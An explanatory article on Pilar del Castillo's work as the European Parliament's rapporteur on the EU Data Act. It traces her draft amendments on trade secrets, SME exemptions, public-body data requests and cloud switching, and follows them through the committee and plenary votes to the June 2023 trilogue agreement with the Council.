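# Pilar del Castillo as the European Parliament's rapporteur on the EU Data Act

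## The Data Act proposal and the rapporteur's job

The Data Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, is a European Union law on who may use the data that connected products generate. Connected products, such as tractors, cars, factory machines and washing machines, are physical items that collect data on their use or surroundings and can transmit it. The European Commission proposed the law on 23 February 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its text on 27 June 2023. Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, was the rapporteur, which meant she drafted Parliament's position on the bill and led its negotiators.

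Del Castillo belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and coordinated the group's work in the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), which led on the Data Act. She had earlier been rapporteur for the directive on the security of network and information systems, the regulation on BEREC (the body of European telecoms regulators), and the EU's cloud computing strategy.

### Data that the owner cannot reach

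When a farmer buys a tractor, the readings from its engine and sensors may go only to the manufacturer. The European Commission proposed to change that in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). According to the Commission, manufacturers decide through product design which data a product generates and who can access them, although they have no legal right to those data. The owner then depends on the manufacturer for repair and maintenance, and independent workshops that might charge less lack the diagnostic data. Under the bill, whoever owns, rents or leases the product is the user, and the company that controls access to the data, often the manufacturer, is the data holder.

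The Commission had consulted the public between June and September 2021 and received 449 responses. Seventy per cent of respondents saw a fairness problem in the way manufacturers control such data. People and organisations chose whether to respond, so the figure does not measure wider opinion. Companies and business associations submitted 227 of the responses, while individual members of the public submitted only 58.

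The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gave individuals a right to move their personal data from one service to another. Madiega (2022) writes in *The Data act*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, that this right had stayed largely theoretical for connected products because it does not cover continuous or real-time access. It also did not help a company that wanted the data from its own machines.

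Del Castillo inherited a remedy that many people disliked, for opposing reasons. Madiega reports that VDMA, which represents European mechanical engineering companies, wanted data sharing between businesses to stay voluntary and saw a duty to share as a threat to investment in research. Some academic critics instead expected the new user right to be largely ineffective because it covered too little data, lacked technical interoperability and made each transaction expensive.

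### What the Commission proposed

Chapter II, the core of the bill, would require manufacturers to design products so that users could access the data easily and by default. Customers would have to be told what data a product was likely to generate before they bought or leased it. If users could not access the data directly from the product, the data holder would have to supply it free of charge, without undue delay and, where applicable, in real time. Users could also tell the data holder to send the data to a third party, such as an independent repair shop. The data holder could use non-personal data only under a contract with the user.

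These rights had limits. Neither the user nor the third party could use the data to develop a competing product, so the workshop could use the tractor's data for repairs but not to build a rival tractor. The largest online platforms, designated as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, could not receive data under these rights. The user would receive trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable confidential information protected by Directive 2016/943, only if the measures necessary to keep them confidential were in place. The bill did not cover personal computers, tablets and smartphones.

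The proposal exempted from Chapter II the products of micro and small enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 50 staff. It did not exempt those of medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250, although the EU counts all three groups as SMEs.

Under Chapter III, the terms between the data holder and a business that receives the data would have to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The data holder could ask the recipient for reasonable compensation, but an SME would pay no more than the direct cost of supplying the data. If the two disagreed, they could go to a certified dispute settlement body, which would have 90 days to decide. Its decision would bind them only if both had agreed to that beforehand.

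Chapter IV covers contracts that a stronger company dictates to an SME. An unfair term on data would not bind the SME if it had tried to negotiate the term and failed. The unfairness test would not apply to the price. Some terms, such as a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence, would always be unfair. Others, such as a clause that stops the SME from obtaining a copy of data it generated, would be presumed unfair unless the stronger company shows otherwise.

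Under Chapter V, on business-to-government sharing, companies would have to give data to public bodies in cases of exceptional need. Small and micro enterprises were again exempt. The European Commission recognised three such cases:

- a public body needs the data to respond to a public emergency;
- it needs them, for a limited time and purpose, to prevent an emergency or recover from one;
- it lacks the data for a specific task that the law gives it, and either cannot get them in time by other means or would spare companies paperwork by using this procedure.

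Data for an emergency response would be free. In the other cases the company could claim its costs plus a reasonable margin. It would have five working days to contest an emergency request and 15 to contest any other. Madiega records that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor thought the grounds for requesting data were far too loose and asked for much stricter definitions.

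Chapter VI of the proposal covers cloud computing. The EU had until then relied on industry codes of conduct to help customers change provider, with little effect. The proposal would require providers to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to switching and to phase out switching charges. Providers would normally have 30 days to complete a switch, or up to six months if they could show that 30 days was technically unfeasible. After the switch, the customer would have "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service would keep a minimum level of the old one's functionality.

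Chapter VII covers access by non-EU authorities to non-personal data stored in the EU. Cloud providers would have to take all reasonable measures to prevent access that conflicts with EU law. A foreign court order would in principle be recognised only if it were based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, the foreign legal system would have to meet specific conditions, such as requiring the decision to be reasoned and proportionate and allowing a court to review it.

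The proposal's short Chapter X limited a special right that EU law has given since 1996 to anyone who invests substantially in a database, even an unoriginal one. Manufacturers might have invoked this right to keep machine data to themselves, so the Commission proposed that it should not apply to databases of such data.

### What a rapporteur does and cannot do

The Commission drafts EU laws of this kind but cannot adopt them. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, a bill becomes law only when Parliament and the Council both approve the same text. Parliament's lead committee on a bill appoints the rapporteur. For the Data Act, that committee was ITRE, which appointed del Castillo on 31 March 2022.

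Her first task was to write a draft report, a list of her proposed changes to the Commission's text for the committee to vote on. She submitted it on 14 September 2022, with 94 amendments (European Parliament, 2022). Other committee members could then table their own amendments until 9 November 2022, according to the Parliament transparency unit's reply to a request for documents (AsktheEU, *4CT 2022/0047(COD) Data Act*).

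Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2022/0047(COD)* lists 219 amendments on the Data Act by Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Social Democrat, and its *214 Amendments of Damian BOESELAGER related to 2022/0047(COD)* lists those by Boeselager, a German Green. Both were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for the other political groups and negotiate compromises with the rapporteur. Del Castillo had four others to negotiate with: Alin Mituța of the liberal Renew group, Margarita de la Pisa Carrión of the conservative ECR, Elena Lizzi of the nationalist ID and Elena Kountoura of The Left.

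The EPP needed other groups' votes to pass the bill in ITRE. It cast 19 of the committee's 70 votes, and even with the 14 Social Democrats it would have fallen short of half. A rapporteur and her shadows therefore try to merge competing amendments into common texts before the vote. The committee adopts the final text as its report, which may differ from the rapporteur's draft on any point, and the plenary of all members can change it again.

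The plenary vote gives the rapporteur a mandate for the trilogues, the closed meetings in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text. The Council's presidency, which rotates between governments every six months, gets its mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. In the trilogues the rapporteur speaks for Parliament, with the shadow rapporteurs on her team. She can judge which concessions are worth making, but any deal is provisional until the committee, the plenary and the Council have each approved it. She has an advantage over other members because she writes the first draft and takes part in every stage.

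### Three other committees with a share

Del Castillo was not in charge of drafting every part of the bill. In July 2022 Parliament announced that three further committees would be "associated" with ITRE, the lead committee, under Rule 57 of its Rules of Procedure. Opinions from other committees are ordinarily advisory, but the lead committee must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they concern matters within the associated committee's exclusive competence.

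The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) handled the chapter on cloud switching, with Adam Bielan of the ECR as its rapporteur. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) and the Green member Sergey Lagodinsky handled personal data. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) handled the database right in Chapter X, with the Spanish Social Democrat Ibán García del Blanco responsible.

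In the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), García del Blanco also claimed exclusive powers for JURI over trade secrets. Del Castillo's draft lists Chapters VI and X and the protection of personal data as the other committees' responsibility, but not trade secrets. The list begins with "notably", so it may be incomplete, but she did amend the trade-secret provisions herself.

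Del Castillo writes that she "has not focused" on the provisions she conceded, but three of her 94 amendments change the cloud chapter. Two make small changes. Providers would have to remove only "significant" obstacles to switching, and contracts would have to be "simple and conspicuous". The third is more serious for customers trying to leave a provider, because it would have weakened their protection by deleting the six-month limit on the longer transition period. Her justification was that moving a large industrial platform can take more time.

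On matters outside their exclusive competence, the associated committees could only try to persuade ITRE. The Commission had proposed giving companies 12 months to prepare before the law applied. IMCO wanted 24, and ITRE chose 18 (European Parliament, 2023). IMCO had adopted its opinion on 24 January 2023 by 33 votes to 7, with five Greens and two members of The Left against. LIBE adopted its own a week later by 56 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

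### The calendar and the votes

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2022 | Commission presents the proposal | | | |
| 31 March 2022 | ITRE appoints del Castillo | | | |
| 14 September 2022 | Del Castillo submits her draft report | | | |
| 9 February 2023 | ITRE adopts its report | 59 | 0 | 11 |
| 14 March 2023 | Plenary adopts Parliament's negotiating position | 500 | 23 | 110 |
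| 27 June 2023 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach agreement | | | |
| 19 July 2023 | ITRE approves the agreement | 63 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 November 2023 | Plenary adopts the final text | 481 | 31 | 71 |
| 27 November 2023 | Council adopts the law | | | |
| 13 December 2023 | Presidents of Parliament and Council sign it | | | |
| 22 December 2023 | Publication in the Official Journal | | | |

The dates from the March plenary onwards, except for the June agreement and the July committee vote, come from EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0047/COD COM (2022) 68*, the EU's official register. The register lists the proposal under 24 February 2022, the day the Council received it.

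Nobody in ITRE voted against the report in February 2023. According to the roll call in the European Parliament report, every EPP, Social Democrat, Renew and Green vote was in favour, along with five from the ECR and one from a member without a group. All six ID members, all three members from The Left, one ECR member and one member without a group abstained. The nine Greens on ITRE backed a bill whose cloud provisions their colleagues in IMCO had opposed two weeks before. Of the six shadow rapporteurs, four voted for the report, Kountoura abstained and Lizzi did not take part.

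The Left abstained again in the March plenary. Its leader, Manon Aubry, complained that the text did not go far enough, and the group thought it weak on privacy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its position for future inter-institutional negotiations on Data Act*. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Data Act* (2023), shows that del Castillo asked straight after the vote for the bill to go back to committee for negotiations. This kept Parliament's first reading open, so a negotiated text could later replace the March one. The talks also had to wait for the Council, whose ambassadors reached their common position later that month, according to the European Parliament's *Data act* overview.

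The July count comes from Agence Europe's *Data Act, MEPs approve provisional political agreement* (2023) and the November count from the law firm Hunton. Between the two plenary votes, support rose from 79% to just under 83% of those voting, counting abstentions, while votes against rose from 23 to 31. The Council then approved Parliament's text unchanged, so the bill needed no second reading.

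## What del Castillo proposed and what Parliament adopted

Del Castillo's main principle, set out in the explanatory statement to her draft report of September 2022, was that users must have access to the data their products generate and must therefore be able to share it. But she said the law must not create considerable new costs or legal uncertainty for companies. She expected this to be difficult, because one set of rules would cover every industry and affect companies differently depending on what they made and whether they also sold services or repairs.

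The text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 March 2023 lists the changes without the names of those who proposed them. Where the wording matches del Castillo's draft, she probably influenced it, but other members may have asked for the same thing.

### Data in the form the product generated them

The Commission's proposal covered all data generated by the use of a product. Del Castillo narrowed this to data that the data holder can access, so a manufacturer would not have to collect readings that its product never stores or transmits. She also proposed stricter rules for delivery, under which companies would have to supply the data in a machine-readable format and in the form in which the product generated them, with only the minimal changes that another company needs to use them. They would also have to include metadata, the information needed to interpret the data, such as the unit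 and time of a temperature reading. She argued that recipients without metadata might misread the data or find them useless.

Del Castillo wanted to exclude from the Act data that a company had processed in a sophisticated way, to protect the company's investment, intellectual property and trade secrets. The Commission had said much the same in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law but impose no duties themselves. When ITRE debated the draft on 26 October 2022, del Castillo said the Act should cover raw and pre-processed data, but not data that software had derived by calculation. Agence Europe reported this in Mangin's *Pilar del Castillo gives update on data covered by scope of Data Act*. Kumpula-Natri, the Social Democrats' shadow rapporteur, thought the text was on the right track but wanted more work on the types and format of data.

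Parliament kept del Castillo's rules on form and metadata and wrote the exclusion into the binding articles. Under Articles 3, 4 and 5, companies would not have to share information they derive with "complex proprietary algorithms", particularly by combining the output of several sensors, unless they agreed otherwise with the user. Users would still be entitled to data that had undergone only simple processing, such as a temperature, pressure or speed that software works out from a sensor's signal. A tractor's owner would get the engine temperature, but perhaps not a forecast of engine failure that the manufacturer's software calculates from many sensors.

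Del Castillo excluded prototypes to avoid discouraging investment in research, and Parliament agreed. Under a related provision, Article 5(1a), a customer who used one product to test another that was not yet on sale could pass the test data to a third party only if the customer's agreement with the first product's supplier allowed it. Parliament adopted that provision word for word but dropped a companion rule that would have restricted the customer's own use of the data.

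The two texts also differ on which devices count as connected products. Del Castillo and Parliament both removed the Commission's requirement that a product be movable. Del Castillo excluded devices designed mainly to display, play, or record and transmit content. Parliament excluded only devices whose main function is to store, process or transmit data for others, such as servers. It removed the Commission's exclusion of personal computers, tablets and smartphones, so its text would apparently have covered them.

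### Trade secrets

Del Castillo supported the Commission's plan to make companies disclose trade secrets under confidentiality safeguards, but the plan left open whether a company could refuse a request altogether. Her version of recital 28 would let data holders require users and third parties to preserve secrecy, including through technical means. It would bar them from refusing access because they considered the data a trade secret, since refusals would undermine the law's main objective. She also pointed out that the EU would not review its definition of a trade secret before 2025.

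She responded to companies' concerns by strengthening their protection elsewhere. Safeguards would have to be in place before disclosure. A recipient that obtained data by deception, or used them to develop a competing product, would have to erase them if the data holder asked. Without giving a reason, she also cut from a recital the Commission's statement that users may use the data for any lawful purpose, including by giving them to a service firm that competes with the manufacturer. The right to share data remained in Article 5. Parliament restored the statement and added that lawful purposes can include reverse engineering for repairs.

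In the adopted text, no article allows a data holder to refuse a request outright because the data are a trade secret. Recital 28a likewise bars data holders from undermining the user's right on that ground, although del Castillo's explicit sentence against refusal is gone. Articles 4(3) and 5(8) set out a procedure instead:

1. The data holder identifies which data are trade secrets.
2. It can agree safeguards with the user, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access rules. A third party must agree to safeguards before it receives any secrets, and receives only those strictly necessary for the agreed purpose.
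3. If the user or third party fails to apply the safeguards or breaches confidentiality, the data holder may suspend the sharing of those secrets. It must immediately notify the national data coordinator, an authority that Parliament wanted each member state to appoint.
4. If the user or third party challenges the suspension, the coordinator decides within a "reasonable period" whether sharing resumes and on what conditions.

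Parliament added the power to suspend, which was not in del Castillo's draft. Companies could also delay sharing anything, because the safeguards had to be agreed first and Parliament set no deadline for that.

### The warning of a "data suppression act"

Boeselager, who had negotiated the text for the Greens and supported it, also criticised it sharply in the plenary debate on the morning of the vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Duomenų aktas (diskusijos)* (2023). He praised Parliament for letting users decide who receives their data, but said it had given companies "a million excuses" not to share, naming trade secrets, security, the ban on competing products and complex algorithms. He warned that the Data Act could become a "data suppression act".

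These four exceptions differ in strength. The ban on competing products limits only what recipients do with the data once they have them. A security restriction under Article 4(1b) needs the user's agreement, and the data coordinator can review it. The algorithm exclusion best supports his warning, because it removes data from the law altogether. Parliament did not define "complex", and a user cannot easily check how a manufacturer's software works.

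SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said that repair firms would be excluded. Parliament's text allowed users to send data to independent repairers, but a repairer could still be at a disadvantage if a diagnosis depended on data that the manufacturer's algorithms had processed. Parliament left it to later sector-specific laws to guarantee access to at least the data essential for repairs. Kumpula-Natri, by contrast, told the plenary that repair services would employ more people.

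MEPs on both sides complained about the treatment of trade secrets. Kountoura, The Left's shadow rapporteur, accepted that companies need protection but feared that they would deny users access by invoking secrecy without good reason. Romana Jerković, a Social Democrat, made the same point in writing. Geert Bourgeois of the ECR wanted more legal certainty for companies and better protection of their trade secrets and intellectual property.

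Karen Melchior of Renew and the EPP members Angelika Niebler and Henna Virkkunen replied that Parliament had found a good balance. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, agreed and said the law should protect sensitive business data without creating artificial barriers, especially for SMEs. None of them addressed the exclusion of data processed by complex algorithms.

### Small and medium-sized companies

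Del Castillo wanted to extend the exemptions from Chapter II, on user access, and Chapter V, on business-to-government sharing, to all SMEs. She argued that new design obligations could overburden SMEs, which might also lack the staff and technical resources to answer public bodies' requests. The exemptions would not apply to companies that belonged to a larger group.

Small Business Standards, which represents SMEs in technical standard-setting, welcomed the draft in *Parliament report as a positive step towards SME-friendly data policy* and shared del Castillo's concern about overburdening SMEs. But the exemption would have disadvantaged other small firms. A farmer whose machine came from a manufacturer with 200 employees would have had no right to the machine's data under Chapter II, and neither would the farmer's repair shop. According to Mangin, Kumpula-Natri said at the October debate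 that the exemptions would not be easy to define, especially on company size.

Parliament rejected the wider exemption. Articles 7 and 14 of its text exempted only micro and small enterprises, as the Commission had proposed. A small company would lose its Chapter II exemption if another company subcontracted it to design or make a product. De la Pisa Carrión, the ECR's shadow rapporteur, praised the text for freeing small and medium-sized companies from requirements, although medium-sized ones were still subject to Chapters II and V.

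Parliament widened the protection against unfair contract terms in Chapter IV. The Commission and del Castillo had limited it to SMEs, but Article 13 of the adopted text protects any company on which another company imposes such a term.

### What companies owe public bodies

Del Castillo accepted that companies should have to help public bodies in a crisis, citing the pandemic as evidence. She objected that the proposal would make companies share data free of charge in too many situations. She overstated the problem, since the proposal required free data only for emergency responses.

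Del Castillo's amendment to Article 20 turned the Commission's cap on the price of data, costs plus a reasonable margin, into a minimum. Parliament adopted her wording almost unchanged. According to Mangin, she told ITRE that companies should be paid for data in major events or crises. However, data for an emergency response remained free in both her draft and the adopted text.

Both texts also narrowed the grounds for a request. Del Castillo would have allowed requests to prevent an emergency only if the emergency was "imminent". Parliament dropped that word but set a stricter test. For prevention, recovery or any other task outside an emergency response, a public body would first have to try to obtain the data by voluntary agreement, by purchase and through any existing legal duty to supply them. Companies would have 30 working days to contest such a request, up from 15, although Parliament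 left the old figure in a recital. Public bodies could no longer request data simply to reduce companies' paperwork.

The most disputed change concerned personal data. The Commission had wanted requests to concern non-personal data "insofar as possible". Del Castillo proposed excluding personal data completely, along with data covered by professional secrecy, because both are highly sensitive. Her draft was inconsistent, because another of her amendments described Chapter V as having only "a focus" on non-personal data. Parliament limited the chapter to non-personal data in Articles 1, 14, 15 and 17 and dropped the reference to professional secrecy. Its text was also inconsistent, because under Article 18(5) companies still had to pseudonymise personal data (replace the details that identify people) when a request required its disclosure.

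Breton told the plenary, without giving an example, that the limit would make it considerably harder for public authorities to get data in a crisis, when even pseudonymised data could help them find quick solutions. Melchior said later in the debate that governments would still be able to respond quickly without putting citizens' privacy at risk, but she did not explain how they would manage without the data Breton had in mind.

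Other members thought companies would still have to give governments too much data. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said the duty was much wider than she would have liked, and Bourgeois wanted very strict limits. Cristian Terheş of the ECR went further, calling the law a step towards mass surveillance that would let authorities demand user data from any company. Parliament's text does not support that reading, because it excluded personal data from requests and exempted micro and small enterprises.

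### Other amendments and additions

Parliament also dropped or rewrote several of del Castillo's smaller amendments, most of which would have favoured data holders.

| Subject | Del Castillo's draft | Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Price that a business pays for data (recital 42) | Could reflect a share of expected profit | Costs and, in some cases, a margin |
| Other laws that set a lower price or none (Article 9) | Deletes the clause that allows them | Keeps the clause |
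| Gatekeepers (recital 36) | Confirms that manufacturers may agree by contract to let them use product data | Omits this statement |
| Public body's account of how it processed the data (Article 17) | Due to the company within three months | No such duty |
| Member states' reports to the Commission on public bodies' requests | Within 24 hours of each request | "Regularly" |

Some of the larger additions have no counterpart in her draft. Users would have an explicit right to share non-personal data for commercial purposes. Data holders could pass the product's non-personal data to third parties only to fulfil their contract with the user, although the contract could let them share combined data sets that did not reveal individual readings. Boeselager welcomed the incentives for both sides to trade data, which he thought start-ups needed.

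García del Blanco credited JURI with introducing the data coordinator and the provisions on data literacy, the skills people need to understand and use their data. Melchior regretted that Parliament had not adopted another JURI proposal, which would have made sellers disclose how long a smart device would remain usable. Parliament did require agreements for related services, such as the software a device depends on, to cover the minimum period for updates.

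Parliament's text included a rule from del Castillo's draft that made public bodies liable for damage from a cybersecurity breach if they had not taken the necessary precautions with companies' data. This was one of Parliament's changes to the Commission's proposal. Marie Dauchy, speaking for ID, was therefore wrong when she told the plenary that the text did not differ from the Commission's and contained nothing on cybersecurity.

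### The cloud chapter

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said IMCO's work on the cloud chapter had wrecked the Commission's attempt to open up a market that two large companies dominate, and had cemented Europe's dependence on them.

The time limits support her complaint. Parliament gave providers 90 days to complete a switch instead of 30. If meeting that deadline was technically unfeasible, they would have up to nine months. The Commission had proposed six months, and del Castillo had proposed no limit. Parliament also exempted custom-built services from some of the duties. But it was firm on charges. Consumers would pay nothing to switch once the law entered into force, and businesses would pay nothing after three years.

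Bielan, IMCO's rapporteur, had defended the chapter earlier in the debate. He said legislators should consider the needs of providers as well as users and give companies enough predictability to plan for the long term. Maria da Graça Carvalho, who had worked on the chapter for the EPP, agreed with Geese that a few companies dominated the market, but argued that the text would make switching simpler and cheaper.

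Del Castillo spoke last. She did not answer the individual objections but said she had taken note of everything members had said. She asked them for a strong mandate to negotiate with the Council.

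## The disputes with the Council and the agreement of June 2023

The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating position on 24 March 2023, ten days after Parliament settled its own. The Czech and Swedish presidencies had written six drafts. The governments wanted to define the data more clearly and shifted the focus from types of product to what the data are for. They also added protection for trade secrets and intellectual property, which had been among their most debated subjects, according to Agence Europe's *Member States set out positions for future interinstitutional negotiations on ‘Data Act’*.

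The law firm Linklaters wrote in *EU Data Act* that the Council took up European manufacturers' concern that sharing data would expose their trade secrets. France and Germany shared this concern. On 26 June, the day before the last trilogue, the news service Table.Media reported in *At the end, it is about protecting trade secrets again* that both governments were still dissatisfied with the text. Germany did not want the deal to fail over trade secrets, but France's position was less certain.

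### Three trilogues and 23 technical meetings

The first trilogue, on 29 March, was mainly organisational. The politicians told their officials to start work on the whole bill, and the Swedish presidency and Parliament then did most of the bargaining in technical meetings. The negotiators used a table with columns for the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's texts and a fourth for the draft agreement. They marked settled lines green and those that needed a political decision red.

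On 17 May the ambassadors told the presidency where they could give way on the chapter about business-to-government data sharing. At the second trilogue, on 23 May, negotiators discussed four issues in that chapter and asked officials to find a compromise. By 20 June, after 19 technical meetings, Parliament and the Council had agreed on most of the bill. In *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the presidency listed five open issues: trade secrets, national enforcement, data recipients outside the EU, product security and the start date.

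The ambassadors revised the presidency's mandate on 23 June. Almost everyone wanted to finish under the Swedish presidency, which had only a week left. Negotiators settled the remaining issues at the third trilogue on the night of 27 June. In its *Analysis of the final compromise text* (2023), the presidency counted 23 technical meetings in all.

### Which data the law covers

Parliament had excluded information derived with complex algorithms, while the Council had limited the sharing duty to "readily available" data. The agreement uses the Council's term, meaning data the holder can share without disproportionate effort. At Parliament's request, it also distinguishes product data, such as a tractor's sensor readings, from data generated by a related service, such as an app that controls the tractor.

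The agreed recital 14a limits product data to raw data and data that a company has pre-processed to make them understandable. Companies do not have to invest substantially in cleaning the data. The law therefore excludes forecasts of engine failure, as Parliament wanted, although negotiators removed Parliament's reference to complex algorithms from Article 4(1).

Del Castillo spoke of raw and pre-processed data in October 2022. Three months later, the Swedish presidency replaced "prepared" with "pre-processed" in the Council's draft because it thought the new word better described data that had not required substantial investment. It did not say where it had found the term.

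Manufacturers keep some control, because product data include only what they have designed the product to make retrievable. In *European Parliament and Council ready to start negotiations on EU Data Act*, the law firm CMS had noted the same limit in Parliament's position. But a manufacturer cannot use the limit to keep a reading to itself, because any reading it can retrieve from the tractor counts as product data.

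By 20 June negotiators had deleted from Article 4 one of Parliament's additions on users' rights, the explicit right to share non-personal data for commercial purposes. Users could still have their data sent to a third party under Article 5.

### Who introduced the right of refusal

The Commission had left open whether companies could refuse a request because the data were a trade secret. Recital 28a of the Czech presidency's compromise text of 5 August 2022 barred such refusals because they "would undo the intended effects of this Regulation". Recital 28 of del Castillo's draft, submitted almost six weeks later, barred them in nearly the same words and for the same reason.

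The two documents also match almost word for word on protecting trade secrets by technical means, on contracts between data holders and third parties, and on manufacturers' freedom to share data with gatekeepers. Del Castillo may have borrowed from the Czech text, which came first, or both may have used a common source. Either way, she probably did not come up with the ban on refusals herself.

Sweden took over the Council presidency in January 2023. The Council's fourth compromise text, of 24 January, strengthened the safeguards for trade secrets but did not list a right of refusal among its changes. The fifth, of 21 February, introduced a right for companies to reject requests in exceptional circumstances to protect trade secrets or intellectual property. ITRE had adopted its report 12 days earlier, so the report was not a response to this proposal.

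The Council narrowed the right before approving its mandate in March. The article now covered only trade secrets, and a company had to show that disclosure was "highly likely" to cause it serious damage despite the safeguards. The accompanying recital described such damage as significant economic losses, which could, for example, threaten the company's survival.

The right of refusal thus came from the Swedish presidency, not from del Castillo, Parliament or the Commission's proposal. The presidency did not name the governments that had asked for it. France and Germany are plausible candidates, but Table.Media reported their dissatisfaction only four months later.

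According to Linklaters, members of Parliament were reluctant to accept the Council's idea because companies could unilaterally refuse to share data and so undermine the law. The firm cited press reports that the Commission would accept the idea if companies refused only on an "exceptional basis". By 20 June Parliament was seeking to limit the exception and make sharing the default.

In the final version, a company can refuse access only case by case, for specific data, and where the likely damage is economic. These were modest gains for Parliament because the Council's recital already mentioned economic losses and case-by-case reasons, but the agreement put these limits into the binding articles.

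### How the trade secret rule works

The final rule has three steps:

1. **Safeguards:** The data holder identifies the trade secrets and agrees proportionate safeguards with the user or third party before sharing them.
2. **Withholding or suspension:** If they cannot agree, the data holder may withhold the trade secrets. If the recipient breaks the agreement, the data holder may suspend sharing, as in Parliament's text. It must explain its decision in writing and notify the national authority.
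3. **Refusal:** In exceptional circumstances, the data holder may refuse access to specific data even if the recipient accepts the safeguards. It must demonstrate that it is highly likely to suffer serious economic damage from the disclosure.

The user or third party can challenge any of these decisions in court or complain to the national authority. If the data holder agrees, they can also take the dispute to a settlement body.

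The technical talks produced an explicit power that neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed. This power lets companies withhold data when they cannot agree on safeguards with whoever requests it. Companies may use it more often than outright refusal, because they do not have to prove likely damage. A manufacturer could demand burdensome safeguards and withhold the data if a repairer rejected them. The safeguards must be proportionate, but the repairer would have to complain if they were not.

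### A farmer, a tractor maker and a repairer

Suppose a farmer asks a large tractor maker to send vibration readings from the gearbox to an independent repairer in the EU. The maker objects that the readings are a trade secret because they reveal how the gearbox works.

Under the Commission's proposal, the repairer would receive only the readings strictly necessary for the repair, and only after taking the confidentiality measures it had agreed with the maker. The proposal did not settle what would happen if they could not agree.

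Del Castillo's draft kept these conditions. The maker could have insisted on technical protection, perhaps by letting the repairer view the readings but not copy them. The farmer could have cited recital 28 to argue that the maker had no right to refuse just because the readings were secret, though her ban on such refusals would have been stronger in an article than in a recital.

Under Parliament's text, the maker could wait to share the readings until the safeguards were in place. It could suspend sharing if the repairer then ignored the safeguards or leaked the readings, and the national data coordinator would decide whether sharing should resume. The maker could not refuse a repairer that had done everything asked.

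Under the final law, the maker can sometimes refuse to disclose the readings, but it would have to show that disclosing these particular readings was highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the repairer's safeguards. Losing the repair job should not be enough, because the damage must come from disclosure of the secret and the law aims to encourage competition in repairs. The maker would have a better case if the repairer planned to process the readings in a country where trade secrets are hard to protect, a factor the Council listed in its mandate.

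### Requests from public bodies

Parliament had excluded personal data from business-to-government sharing, while the Council would have let public bodies request it with safeguards. Under the agreement, public bodies can request personal data only to respond to a public emergency. This addresses Breton's concern about crises and keeps Parliament's exclusion in all other cases. The Commission must examine the treatment of personal data when it reviews the law.

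Requests to mitigate or recover from an emergency now fall under the rules for other public-interest tasks, so they cannot cover personal data. The Council also succeeded in having official statistics named as one of these tasks. Among EU bodies, only the Commission, the European Central Bank and bodies such as EU agencies can make requests under the chapter.

The Council prevailed on micro and small enterprises, which the Commission and Parliament had exempted from the whole chapter. In January 2023 the Swedish presidency proposed that even the smallest companies should answer emergency requests, with a right to compensation, and the agreement follows that proposal. Del Castillo's draft had exempted all SMEs, so the agreement is further from her draft than the Commission's original text was.

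### Exemptions for smaller manufacturers

Parliament had already rejected del Castillo's wider exemption on user access. The Council's drafts offered medium-sized manufacturers more limited relief. From August 2022 they included a recital covering companies that had only just become medium-sized and medium-sized companies launching a new product. It would give them some time before competitors could use the data to offer services for their products.

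Article 7 of the published law sets this period at one year in both cases and keeps the permanent exemption for micro and small enterprises. A medium-sized tractor maker is therefore exempt for one year for each new product, but del Castillo would have exempted it altogether.

Like Parliament, the Council had extended the protection against unfair contract terms to all companies, so they had no dispute to settle there.

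### Security, enforcement and the start date

Parliament wanted users and data holders to be able to restrict data sharing by contract if it could undermine a product's security. The governments had discussed and rejected such a rule, but the presidency asked them on 20 June to reconsider. The agreement allows these restrictions where sharing could seriously harm people's health, safety or security. This was a win for Parliament, though del Castillo's original draft had proposed leaving security concerns to laws for particular sectors.

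Parliament wanted each member state to have a new authority, a single data coordinator, to enforce the act. The Council preferred to let countries divide the work among several authorities, with one of them coordinating. The agreement largely follows the Council. Where a country has several authorities, the coordinating one is also the single point of contact and may be called the "data coordinator". Parliament kept the name and the contact point but not the single enforcement authority. Del Castillo's draft had not included a coordinator and had instead proposed that national authorities help one another, with the European Data Innovation Board, an advisory body, supporting their cooperation.

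The Council wanted the law to apply to data recipients anywhere in the world, but Parliament wanted to limit it to recipients in the EU because it doubted that authorities could enforce the rules elsewhere. The final law adopts Parliament's position, so a farmer cannot use it to have data sent to a repairer established only in the United States.

Parliament wanted to give companies 18 months to prepare for the law, instead of the Commission's 12. The Council's draft had also set 18 months until the Swedish presidency raised the figure to 24 in February 2023. The negotiators agreed on 20. The law entered into force on 11 January 2024 and has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Shortly before the deal, Linklaters wrote in *EU’s new Data Act is almost here* that manufacturers would have a further year before new products had to meet the design requirements.

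The cloud chapter was not among the five issues left for the last trilogue. The presidency had already accepted several of Parliament's additions, including a ban on obstacles that stop customers from separating one cloud service from another, and a duty to act in good faith when a customer switches.

### Del Castillo's part in the closed meetings

The presidency's notes attribute Parliament's positions to "the EP" rather than to individual members. They are briefings for governments, not minutes, so they do not show what del Castillo argued in the trilogues, what she offered in return for a concession, or whether a compromise came from her, a shadow rapporteur or an official. She led Parliament's team, but that alone is not enough to credit her personally with what it won.

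The agreed text gives some evidence of her influence. Its recital 14 covers connected products "with the exception of prototypes", the same phrase as in her draft. The Council's February 2023 version lacked this phrase, so the Council probably accepted it from Parliament during the talks.
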